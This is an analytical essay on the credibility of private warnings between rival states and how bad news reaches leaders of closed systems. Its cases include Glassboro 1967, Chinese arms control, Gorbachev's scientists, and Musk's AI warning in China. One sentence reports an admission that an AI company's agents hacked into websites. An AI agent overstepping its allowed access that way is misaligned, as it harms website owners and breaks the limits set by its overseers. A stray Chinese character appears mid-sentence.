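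His scientists can also err in the other direction. If they dislike the rival and are reluctant to agree with him, they might confirm a real danger only half the time and a false one only 2 per cent of the time. They would confirm less often, but a confirmation would raise his belief in the danger to about 61 per cent.

### What makes a warning more credible

Belmar's president need not worry much about Arvia's honesty if his scientists can reproduce the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker may withhold information but cannot lie. If the Arvian virologist hands over her blood tests and a sample of the virus, Belmar's scientists can repeat her work. She could still omit the results of forty vaccinated technicians who stayed well, so Belmar's scientists should ask for the complete records. A bigger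 problem is that the sample may also help Belmar make a weapon.

Sometimes the evidence is too sensitive to share, and the president has to judge the speaker's credibility instead. A warning is easier to believe when it includes an admission that hurts the speaker. Arvia embarrasses itself by saying that its own laboratory infected four people, and if it only wanted to slow Belmar down, it could have invented a less humiliating story. OpenAI made this kind of admission when it acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, though a company that says its products are dangerously capable may also be boasting.

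Restraint by the sender is stronger evidence because the sender gives something up. Suppose that a government that believed in the danger would close its own laboratory half the time, and a government that did not would close it one time in twenty. If the president sees Arvia close its laboratory, his belief that Arvia is sincere should rise from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. But he has to be able to see the closure and rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a budget cut or a research programme that was already failing.

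A messenger's record matters for a similar reason. In the numerical example, the rival's warning was weak because he would have given it 80 per cent of the time even if there were no danger. If he had a record of raising false alarms in only 10 per cent of such cases, his warning would raise the leader's belief to 33 per cent, about as high as the leader's own scientists could raise it without him. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to build a record on them, so a messenger has to earn one on smaller matters, for instance by being right about a minor leak or by contradicting his own government when he thinks it is wrong.

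Repeated contact gives the listener time to check those smaller claims. It also lets him notice changes, as Szilard did in Moscow when his colleagues no longer brought up nuclear tests. A speaker who expects to come back next year has more to lose from lying. This gives some protection against lies from a scientist who values his reputation, but not much against lies from a government, which can send someone else.

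### Research on private signals

Many scholars of international relations used to think that private messages between adversaries conveyed almost nothing. They thought a government could show its intentions only by taking on some burden or risk, such as moving troops or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Trager's main counterexample is from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck replied privately and delicately that he could not guarantee neutrality. He had mobilized no troops and made no public commitment, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

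Trager explains this with a bargaining model in which a threatened state can arm, find new allies or strike first, as well as give in or resist. Germany therefore took a risk when it told Russia that it might be an enemy. The message was only words, but Russia could respond in one of these ways if it believed them. Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria.

This explanation only partly applies to warnings, because a state may suffer if its rival believes a threat but usually gets what it wanted if the rival believes a warning of shared danger. Trager's later book, *Diplomacy* (2017), has a closer parallel. He argues that a state can credibly tell another that it fears a conflict with a third country, because it is exposing a weakness that the listener could exploit. A government that admits it may lose control of its own AI systems takes a similar risk.

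The book tests its arguments on records that the British Foreign Office printed between 1855 and July 1914. Trager coded the inferences that British officials drew about other states' intentions and added detailed case studies. In Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-16*, four political scientists praise the work but raise several problems with it:

- Todd Hall points out that the records contain only the signals that officials noticed and chose to write down. He also doubts that findings about European diplomats, who shared many rules and expectations, apply to states that do not agree on what game they are playing.
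- Anne Sartori notes that diplomats may write to impress their superiors.
- Brian Rathbun thinks the theory works because people are spiteful. A purely rational government would not punish a rival on one issue for being difficult on another, and without that punishment the message would carry no risk.
- Marcus Holmes objects that the listener decides what counts as costly. When the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat went to Israel in 1977, his foreign minister resigned and the Arab League expelled Egypt, but Israeli defence officials still worried that the visit was a trick.

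Hall's point about shared expectations seems the most serious for warnings to closed political systems, where foreigners often do not know what their hosts will take as a sign of good faith.

Other researchers emphasize meeting in person. Robert Jervis, introducing Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-4*, wrote that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations, which most academic theories ignore. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, proposed an explanation from neuroscience. According to de Posch's (2018) review of his later book, Holmes relies on the idea that a mirror system in the brain simulates other people's intentions when we watch them. Neuroscientists disagree about how much this system can explain, and applying laboratory findings about brain activity to a summit between two heads of government requires many assumptions. Personal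 meetings often fail to produce trust, and Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, tried to explain why leaders bond in some cases and not in others.

*Knowing the Adversary* (2014), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments judge an adversary. It uses archives on British views of Nazi Germany and on the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. She found that leaders tended to rely on vivid personal impressions and on evidence that fitted their existing beliefs, while their intelligence agencies mostly looked at military capabilities. Her study, like Trager's, is limited by its reliance on surviving documents, and it has only three main cases. If she is right, a visitor may persuade a leader without persuading the analysts who brief him.

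Personal impressions can also be wrong. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in 1938 and came away thinking he could rely on Hitler's word. At best, a face-to-face meeting shows whether the speaker believes what he says, and an honest Arvian virologist may still have misread her blood tests.

### Glassboro, June 1967

In June 1967, American leaders privately gave a warning of this kind to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, about anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. They argued that if one side defended its cities, the other would build more missiles to get through, leaving both poorer and no safer. This is a warning in Schelling's narrower sense, about the speaker's own likely response, and it is uncomfortably close to a threat.

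The Soviet Union had already started building an ABM system around Moscow. The Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, gave this as one reason Johnson would soon have to decide on an American system. In January 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the question to him in front of the military chiefs and several current and former science advisers. The White House minutes, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, record the argument that a missile defence makes the other side overbuild. So the Americans were probably sincere in what they later told Kosygin, but he had no way to know this because the minutes were top secret.

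Johnson and Kosygin met on 23 and 25 June at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin had come to the United Nations to support the Arab states after the Six-Day War. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary by Benjamin Read probably dating from the following February, describes their talks on missiles. On the first morning, Johnson asked for ABM negotiations, which he hoped to announce that day. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension.

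At lunch Johnson asked McNamara to explain. McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin asked what mankind would gain if the two countries gave up defences but kept building offensive weapons. He also complained about a recent speech in which, as he understood it, McNamara had favoured offensive weapons because they were cheaper. According to a declassified study of summits in the Reagan Library's collection, he called this a commercial approach to a moral problem. McNamara said Kosygin had misunderstood him, and Johnson repeated this in the afternoon, but Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by the speech. A National Security Archive photo caption (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

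Johnson tried again over lunch on 25 June. According to the State Department memorandum, he said he had held off authorizing full development of ABMs to give the two countries time to explore the question. He asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only defensive systems, which Johnson denied. Kosygin also said that discussing smaller budgets would be "academic" while the United States was spending more than $20 billion on the war in Vietnam.

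Kosygin had at least three reasons to refuse. The United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union in 1967, so a limit on defences alone would have left the Soviet Union behind in offence and without protection. He also could not easily be seen making deals with a country that was bombing a Soviet ally. And he may not have had the authority. The CIA had told Johnson that Kosygin was losing ground to Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, and a senior State Department official thought he would only be able to restate known positions. Kosygin could have understood McNamara perfectly well and still refused for any of these reasons.

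The warning was also weak by the credibility tests described earlier. The Americans offered Kosygin no calculations that his own engineers could check. Johnson's restraint on ABMs was real but easy to discount when he had so many offensive missiles and was at war in Vietnam. McNamara was running that war, and the part of his record that Kosygin brought up was a speech Kosygin disliked. Johnson's eagerness to announce talks the same day probably made him seem more interested in a political success than in a shared danger.

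Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought the setting was wrong as well. He discussed it that August over lunch in Moscow with an American, evidently Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, whose letter about the conversation is at the National Security Archive (1967). Speaking personally, Dobrynin said that Johnson should not have had McNamara make his case in front of so many people. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two of them talked privately. Thompson added that the leaders' lunch had ended before McNamara finished. The leaders' talks were not very private. According to the guest list, nineteen people joined them for the second lunch, including a KGB general and the head of the Soviet foreign ministry's press department.

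Dobrynin also hinted at an argument inside the Soviet government. He said a diplomat found it hard to argue his case on missile defence because opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that he could not dispute. The Americans may therefore have needed to convince Soviet engineers and officers more than they needed to convince Kosygin.

### From Glassboro to the 1972 treaty

American restraint ended in September 1967, when McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system, officially against China. According to the State Department history of the period, Kosygin finally agreed in June 1968 to talks on both offensive missiles and ABMs. The two governments planned a summit announcement for 21 August, but the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia the day before, and the talks did not start until November 1969, under Richard Nixon.

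Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country two ABM sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. On the same day they signed an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles. Together, the agreements were close to what McNamara had proposed at lunch and met Kosygin's demand to deal with offensive weapons at the same time.

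McNamara's warning at Glassboro may not have led to the 1972 treaty. Several other things had changed by then, and some of them could have produced a treaty without it.

Parity, meaning rough equality in nuclear forces, is the best explanation for the timing. The Soviet Union built missiles quickly after 1967 and caught up with the United States in land-based ones by about the end of the decade. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (Downs, 1968), a radio and television commentary from the day Johnson announced the talks, already gave parity as the reason Soviet generals had accepted them. Downs was a journalist making an inference, but it fits Kosygin's objections the year before. Parity changed what a Soviet leader would lose by stopping, not what he believed about ABMs, so Kosygin might still have refused in 1967 even if he had believed everything McNamara told him.

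Parity does not explain why the Soviet Union gave up most of its right to defend its cities. It could have sought a limit on offensive weapons alone and continued to build ABMs, which Kosygin had treated as morally better than offensive weapons. Cost explains only part of the decision. At Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin told Johnson that Soviet agencies kept asking him for more money for peaceful projects and went away disappointed, yet he still refused to limit ABMs.

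Technology changed more, as both countries were developing missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. An attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The Soviet Union also had experience of building the Moscow system and faced the prospect of a better American one. That prospect is a rival explanation for the whole agreement. On this view, Soviet leaders limited their ABMs to stop the Americans from building theirs, and American deployment persuaded them to do so after restraint had failed.

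Persuasion is hard to separate from these causes because McNamara's warning was partly a prediction about technology and cost. If Soviet engineers later found that the Moscow system was expensive and easy to overwhelm, they were confirming his prediction, whether or not they remembered it. Some Soviet scientists came to share his view, which would have made his argument easier to use in the debate that Dobrynin described.

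The American records show what Johnson and McNamara said, but not what the Soviet leadership thought about it afterwards. Judging from the sequence of events, I think parity mostly explains when the talks began, while technology and cost mostly explain the strict limits on ABMs. The warning probably helped somewhat by giving Soviet officials an argument they could test for themselves, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

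## How leaders in closed political systems learn about dangers

The American argument against missile defence had a more lasting effect on Soviet physicists than on Kosygin at Glassboro. In 1983 some of them wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, recalling that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet colleagues of the argument in the late 1960s. According to von Hippel (2013), an American physicist who chaired the federation in 1983, its director had gone to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to make the case. These accounts are better evidence of persuasion than the Glassboro records, though they come from people who wanted the 1972 treaty to survive. But a leader depends on other people to tell him about a danger, so he may know nothing about it even when his state employs scientists who understand it well.

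### Where bad news disappears

Suppose a technician in Belmar catches the virus despite her vaccination. To reach the president, the news has to pass through the director of the laboratory, the health minister and the president's chief of staff. The director may lose his funding if he reports it. The minister appointed the director and praised the programme last month. The chief of staff decides which papers the president sees, and he knows what the president likes to read. Each of them can delay or obscure the news without lying, by waiting for another test or moving the infection to the fourth page of a report on vaccine progress.

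If each of the three officials passes on bad news two-thirds of the time, the president hears it about 30 per cent of the time. The bigger problem is how he interprets silence. Suppose he initially puts the chance that the virus is dangerous at 5 per cent, and assumes that the technicians would notice if it were and that nobody raises false alarms. If each official passed on bad news 95 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower his estimate to about 0.7 per cent. Since each does so only two-thirds of the time, it should fall only to about 3.6 per cent. A president who wrongly thinks his officials are candid will therefore underestimate the danger roughly fivefold. He may also find Arvia's warning absurd, since he assumes that his own people would have told him.

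*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) draws on rare evidence of what officials withhold from their superiors. It analyzes leaked emails from a Communist Party propaganda department in a Chinese prefecture, the level of government between a county and a province. The department monitored complaints that citizens posted online and described 3,423 of them in 643 reports from 2012 to 2014. It sent some reports up to the province and kept others inside the prefecture. It was more likely to pass up complaints about schools or pollution than complaints of graft or violence by the prefecture's own government. It also tended to hold back accusations against counties whose leaders had hometown or career ties to the prefecture's leaders.

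Most of these complaints remained visible on websites that the prefecture did not control, so provincial officials could have read them if they had known where to look. The department mostly omitted information rather than falsifying it, which makes the practice hard to punish. The study covers only one prefecture, and it concerns corruption rather than technical dangers. But concealment is presumably easier at a secret laboratory, because an accident there implicates the people who have to report it and no angry citizens are posting about it online. Officials also sometimes falsify information outright. Pan and Chen cite research on the famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. It found that provincial leaders with stronger career ambitions were more likely to falsify agricultural procurement figures, and that more people died as a result.

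Egorov and Sonin (2024) find that dictators end up, "almost as a rule", in an informational vacuum among loyal but incompetent subordinates, even though their own survival depends on knowing what is going on. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a model of how this happens. Repression makes a ruler safer for now but increases what he would lose if he fell. He therefore values loyalty in his subordinates more and competence less, and he makes more mistakes.

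Much of this research is about what rulers don't know about other people, rather than about technological dangers. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the political economist Ronald Wintrobe's idea that repression can make a ruler less secure by leaving him with less information about discontent. Frightened citizens conceal what they think, but a virus infects people in the same way under any government, and a competent scientist can measure it. In principle, a ruler should therefore find it easier to learn about a dangerous technology than about his own popularity, but in practice he may have nobody looking for such dangers. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) explains that rulers need information about the intentions of other powerful people and the grievances of the public. An official whose job is to detect plots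 has no particular reason to read a report on laboratory safety.

How a leader organises his ministries also affects what he hears. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) finds that leaders miscalculate less when their institutions are "integrated", meaning that ministries can get information to the leader and compete over its quality. "Fragmented" institutions have trouble getting information to him, and "siloed" ones stop ministries from sharing it with each other. In a siloed Belmar, the army and the health ministry might each send the president a weekly report on the virus, but no virologist would see the army's claim that vaccinated staff are safe.

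One of Jost's cases is the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan. After an accident like that, the armed forces are both the main witness and an interested party, so a leader needs someone else who can question their account. He may still prefer not to have such a person, because better information can可 come at the expense of his political security. *Bureaucracies at War* describes this trade-off, which presumably exists because officials who can compare notes can also conspire. *China after Mao* (Jost 2024) says that Chinese leaders after Mao eventually chose siloed institutions for political reasons. Elected leaders make such choices too. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Jost discusses how Lyndon Johnson went wrong in Vietnam and how Mao and Deng Xiaoping did in their own wars.

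The sender's own bureaucracy can also degrade a message before it leaves the country. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) illustrates this with India's negotiations with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965. A private visitor avoids this problem, but his message still has to get through the hosts' bureaucracy unless he meets the leader himself.

### A scientist who can see the leader

The same concentration of power lets a closed system change quickly once someone reaches the leader. If Belmar's leading virologist can telephone the president, she bypasses three officials, and the president can close the laboratory that afternoon without consulting a parliament. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that outsiders had few ways to reach Soviet leaders, but that an idea could become policy quickly once it reached them. As early as 1954, Soviet physicists had used their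 standing to warn their leaders about nuclear war.

The value of direct access to a leader depends on who has it. Joseph Stalin trusted the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and, with Stalin's support, nearly destroyed the field in the Soviet Union. Geneticists knew he was wrong but could not safely say so. Ideally, a foreigner with a warning would therefore find a scientist whom the leader trusts and whom other scientists can safely contradict.

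### Learning and adaptation

A leader may change course after a warning without believing it. Political scientists distinguish learning, in which a leader's beliefs change, from adaptation, in which only his tactics change. Belmar's president has learned if he closes the laboratory because he now thinks the virus could escape, but he has only adapted if he still thinks the laboratory is safe and closes it so that Arvia will keep selling him grain. Arvia cannot tell which has happened, at least for a while.

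A leader can learn about a danger without changing his broader aims or outlook. The president can still want to dominate Arvia but conclude that this virus is a bad way to do it. A private warning is usually meant to achieve only this kind of correction, so a leader who remains as ambitious or suspicious as before may still have learned something.

Several kinds of evidence help to tell learning from adaptation:

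| What to look at | If the president has learned | If he has only adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia stops selling grain | The laboratory stays closed | It reopens |
| A second laboratory that Arvia has never heard of | He closes it too | It carries on |
| A similar virus that nobody has complained about | He orders new precautions | He does nothing |
| Minutes of his private meetings | Officials discuss infections | Officials discuss Arvia |

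The best evidence of whether a leader believes a warning is what he does when he thinks no foreigner is watching. This is also the hardest evidence to get, since minutes of meetings may stay secret for decades. A later change of policy doesn't prove that he was insincere, because a new president who never heard the warning may reopen a laboratory that his predecessor closed out of sincere belief in the danger.

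### China and arms control

China's arms control policy is a good test case because it changed so much. In the late 1970s China stayed outside the agreements against spreading weapons of mass destruction and was somewhat hostile to them. In the early 1980s its companies exported nuclear equipment without safeguards (inspections that check whether a buyer is making weapons), and China gave extensive help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) reports that by the early 2000s China had joined most of the major treaties and issued regulations on nuclear exports, and that these exports were few and under safeguards.

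In "Learning Versus Adaptation", a 1996 article in *The China Journal*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether the underlying beliefs of China's leaders had changed. He concluded that China had mostly adapted. Its diplomats had become more skilled and more concerned about their country's image, but its leaders still saw international politics as a hard competition for power and had not come to see arms control as a source of security in itself.

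The nuclear test ban fits this conclusion. China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to stop testing. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account of its diplomacy, gives two reasons for stopping. China wanted to assure other countries that it would sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on schedule in 1996, and to show that it intended to "adapt itself to the world trend" towards cooperation and smaller arsenals. Both reasons are about how other countries would see China. If the government had come to think testing was dangerous, it would probably have said so.

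Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, later examined how taking part in international institutions might change a government. Its diplomats may copy what others do, respond to praise and criticism, or come to accept the arguments, and only the last of these is learning. Johnston's cases, which Olson (2012) lists in a review, include the test ban and a regional security forum in South-East Asia. Johnston treats the test ban mainly as a response to praise and criticism, and the forum as a place where some Chinese diplomats started to think differently about security. Olson notes that Johnston gives little weight to cases in which other countries offered China something in return.

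Medeiros gives those inducements much more weight. He argues that American policy did the most to change China's behaviour, through offers such as nuclear power technology and satellite launches, and trade sanctions, which the United States imposed six times. If he is right, much of the change was adaptation to rewards and penalties. Two of his observations support this. China came to regard some of its pledges as part of its overall relationship with the United States, and it became less willing to support arms control when the Americans pursued missile defence, which it saw as a threat.

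Beliefs seem to have mattered somewhat, though. The United States pressed China on both nuclear and missile exports, and got much further on nuclear ones. China continued to help missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. Medeiros attributes the difference partly to Chinese officials' beliefs, since they could see why nuclear weapons should not spread but were less convinced about missiles. The American offers on the two subjects also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs.

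Adaptation can also lead to learning later. A government that joins a treaty for the sake of its image still needs people to staff the delegation, read the technical papers and argue with foreign experts. Medeiros describes a community of Chinese arms control specialists that grew over these twenty years and came to help make and carry out commitments. Some of these specialists may have been persuaded even if their superiors were not, and they are the people a foreign scientist is most likely to meet.

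The top-level assumptions look fairly stable three decades after Johnston's article. Wu's *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) finds that China's arms control tradition prioritizes building military capabilities over reassurance and risk reduction, and values a high level of secrecy. Two scholars who surveyed a decade of Chinese writing report in *War on the Rocks* that Chinese strategists generally see arms control in terms of power politics.

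Adaptation may be enough when outsiders can observe the behaviour they want and keep rewarding it. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, so other countries did not need Chinese leaders to dislike testing. But adaptation is a poor substitute for learning when the danger is inside a laboratory that no foreigner can enter.

### Gorbachev's physicists

The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev is the best case of scientists changing a closed government's policy. The central figure was Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, largely from space. Velikhov then organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which wrote a letter asking whether American physicists had changed their minds about missile defence. The physicists replied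 that they had not, and a delegation went to Moscow that November.

Parts of the Soviet missile industry wanted an SDI of their own. One of the industry's bosses had proposed putting interceptors in orbit even before Reagan's speech, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). The leadership invited Velikhov, who had developed high-powered lasers, to help review such proposals, and in 1983 he led a critical study of laser defences. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, explained the weaknesses of the American designs to his Soviet colleagues. Laser stations in orbit would be huge and vulnerable, and a defender would struggle to tell real warheads from light decoys. In 1984 a group under Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin recommended cheap countermeasures instead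 of a matching programme.

That December the Communist Party's Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, one of its younger members, to Britain. Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985. By September Gorbachev was telling *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy". Over the next two years his government phased out most of the Soviet missile-defence programmes he had inherited.

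Gorbachev moved faster on nuclear testing. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped Soviet underground tests and offered to continue the moratorium if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused. Its spokesmen argued that the Soviet Union had just deployed a new generation of warheads, that the Americans still had theirs to test, and that nobody could verify a moratorium. Gorbachev extended it several times anyway, the last time to February 1987.

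The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the Soviet Union would not accept up to five verification inspections a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In October 1985, at a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov told von Hippel that foreigners could put seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Velikhov knew that Americans had hinted at Soviet cheating and thought a credible third party could answer them, according to von Hippel's memoir, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021).

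Von Hippel looked for such a party, and in May 1986 he and Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow. An American government seismologist came, but the Reagan administration was unlikely to let his agency take part. An international group of parliamentarians would go ahead only if the United States joined the moratorium. This left the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, whose physicist Thomas Cochran proposed that it and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over the weekend and then signed an agreement.

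The American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. That month, von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from Norway of a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres away, which instruments had detected during a distant earthquake. Gorbachev's own experts could check this sort of evidence.

Many members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, disliked the project when Velikhov briefed them on it. As Velikhov told the story to von Hippel, Gorbachev then wondered aloud whether it should proceed, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry boss", because the Americans were already there. Velikhov was less daring than this story suggests, since he says in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and with Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the general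 staff, and had permission. Gorbachev and Akhromeyev had probably agreed before most of their colleagues could object.

Even Velikhov could not get everything he asked for. In 1987 he proposed letting foreigners see a laser site at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had described as a missile defence installation, but he got permission only in 1989. The visitors found lasers so weak that an American weapons expert who saw their photographs exclaimed "Toys!" Soviet secrecy had helped the Pentagon exaggerate the programme for those two years.

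Missile talks had stalled over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev offered deep cuts only if the United States kept to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and Reagan would accept no limits on SDI. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's main advisers, wrote a memorandum urging him to negotiate missile cuts separately from SDI. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile two months earlier, argued publicly that SDI would fail on its own. Gorbachev quickly agreed to separate the two issues. That December he and Reagan signed the treaty that eliminated all 2,611 of the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

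### What changed Gorbachev's policy

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* gives scientists and other activists who worked across borders substantial credit for Soviet restraint from Khrushchev's time onwards. Abrams's (2001) review, also titled *Unarmed Forces*, contrasts this with the popular view that Reagan's hard line was decisive. Two other explanations are at least as serious. Military spending was a heavy burden on the struggling Soviet economy, and Gorbachev may have wanted to end the arms race before any physicist spoke to him.

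Economic strain explains why Gorbachev wanted savings. It also helps explain why he liked the advice to answer SDI with countermeasures, which cost much less than a matching programme. But a leader who needs savings still has to learn which weapons he can safely do without, and a general who wanted orbiting interceptors would have given him a different answer. Strain explains even less well why he let Americans set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan, since that saved almost nothing.

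Gorbachev's prior views are harder to separate from the scientists' influence. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), a conversation among Velikhov's friends, Metta Spencer says that he was extremely influential with a succession of leaders beginning with Leonid Brezhnev. If so, he had access to Gorbachev's predecessors but did not get a test moratorium or foreign seismometers from them, which suggests that the change of leader mattered a great deal. Von Hippel writes that Gorbachev and his liberal advisers wanted to end the nuclear arms race, so Gorbachev may have listened to Velikhov partly because they already agreed.

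Gorbachev's policy also changed while he was in power, which his prior views alone cannot explain. He called missile defence a fantasy in 1985 but let it block an agreement until 1987. The scientists' argument that SDI would not work gave him a reason to stop insisting on limits to it. The US Congress had also given him one by restricting SDI to research and development and rejecting the administration's looser reading of the 1972 treaty. He could have separated the missile talks from SDI because he had learned that it was technically hopeless, or because American politicians had made it less threatening. The agreement also came after SDI had been weakened, which fits poorly with the hard-line explanation.

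The explosion of the Chernobyl reactor on 26 April 1986, a few weeks before the Moscow workshop, may also have made Gorbachev more willing to overrule the Politburo's instinct for secrecy. But it cannot explain Velikhov's offer, which he had made six months earlier.

The strongest evidence that Gorbachev learned from the scientists is that his government wound down its own missile defence programmes. A leader who only wanted to impress Western opinion could have denounced SDI and kept the Soviet programmes. The seismic stations are weaker evidence because they were also good publicity. The scientists probably had little influence on Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race but a lot on how he pursued it. Most of the detail comes from the scientists themselves, who would naturally remember their own part best, though they do not claim sole credit.

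### Appealing to the ruler's survival

Velikhov had years of contact with his leaders and technical evidence to show them, whereas Elon Musk spent three days in China in 2023. Musk says he warned there that a superintelligence could displace the Communist Party, which was an appeal to the party's self-interest. A party that monopolises power has the most to lose from anything that takes power away from people, and it would lose just as much if the AI were Chinese. Chinese leaders could accept this argument without trusting Americans or caring about anyone outside China.

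A warning about a threat to the Party's rule may also reach the leader more easily in a closed system, because the Party wants officials to report such threats, whereas an official who says that a favoured programme is dangerous sounds disloyal. But the leader may treat the warning as a familiar political problem, and respond to the risk that machines might overthrow him only by making sure that they don't criticise him.

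Musk thought his visit to China had produced results. On a public audio call in July 2023, he said of Chinese leaders, "I think they are taking action on regulation" (Butts, 2023, *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*). China's internet regulator published rules for generative AI the next day, but the timing alone does not show that his visit led to them.

The dates do not support this. The regulator had released a draft of those rules for public comment on 11 April, about seven weeks before Musk arrived at the end of May. He could have influenced the final version, but it was in several respects looser than the draft, which would be surprising if the leaders had just become frightened of superintelligence. The rules mostly required companies that offered chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values", respect personal data and avoid discrimination, and did not address systems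 escaping human control.

Chowdhury's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'* gives much the same account as Butts, but both articles rely on the same call, so Musk is still the only source for his conversation with China's leaders. On that call Musk was also introducing xAI, his new AI company, and had an obvious interest in appearing both concerned about the technology and influential. He acknowledged that the Chinese side had a fair amount of distrust of the United States. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman on the call, doubted that China would restrain its own AI development.

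The conversation may still have happened and had an effect. Better evidence for Musk's influence would be a Chinese participant's account of the meeting, or an internal instruction from the following weeks about AI systems acting on their own. Without either, his claim shows that a foreigner can probably make this argument to senior Chinese officials, but it is weak evidence that they believed it.

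## How privacy lets a leader change course without losing face

A leader who believes a warning may still ignore it to avoid losing face. Suppose Belmar's president has called the virus laboratory the pride of the nation and sworn never to take orders from Arvia. His own virologists now tell him that the Arvians are right about the danger. If Arvia's ambassador has just demanded on television that he close the laboratory, he can't do it without appearing to obey her. But if she asked him privately, he can close it next month and give a plumbing problem as the reason.

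Belmar's president would be backing down and contradicting himself, and three audiences might notice. He would lose face, or standing in other people's eyes. He might also suffer an audience cost, which is the political damage to a leader at home when people see him back down or contradict himself.

- Ruling colleagues can remove him. They sit in the same meetings, so they usually know that he has changed course, and often why.
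- The public cannot vote him out, but it can strike or riot. It knows mainly what his press prints.
- Foreign governments may conclude that he gives way under pressure, and press him on something else.

Privacy only partly protects the leader. It can hide Arvia's request from the public and other foreign governments, but it seldom hides it from his colleagues and never from Arvia itself.

### Do leaders really pay for backing down?

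The idea of audience costs comes from research on threats. In "Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes" (1994), the political scientist James Fearon modelled a crisis as a public contest in which each government can attack, back down or wait. The longer a leader stands firm in front of his citizens, the more he loses by retreating. A leader who was bluffing would probably have quit early, so his rival can infer that one who holds out is more likely to be serious. Fearon expected democracies to send clearer signals than autocracies because voters can punish a leader who retreats.

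The leader of a closed political system can need privacy too, because voters are not the only people who can impose audience costs. Jessica Weeks argued in "Autocratic Audience Costs" (2008) that many autocrats face them because powerful colleagues can punish a leader for backing down. This deters him only if the colleagues can act together and dislike seeing him back down. It makes his threats credible only if foreigners can also tell that his colleagues could punish him. Weeks tested the argument by measuring how often the target of a military threat answered with a military move of its own. Targets were not significantly less likely to do so when the threat came from a democracy than when it came from most kinds of autocracy. The main exceptions were regimes such as personal dictatorships, where the ruler controls the people who might remove him. A party leader who answers to a committee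 therefore has more to fear from a public retreat than a dictator who has jailed his rivals.

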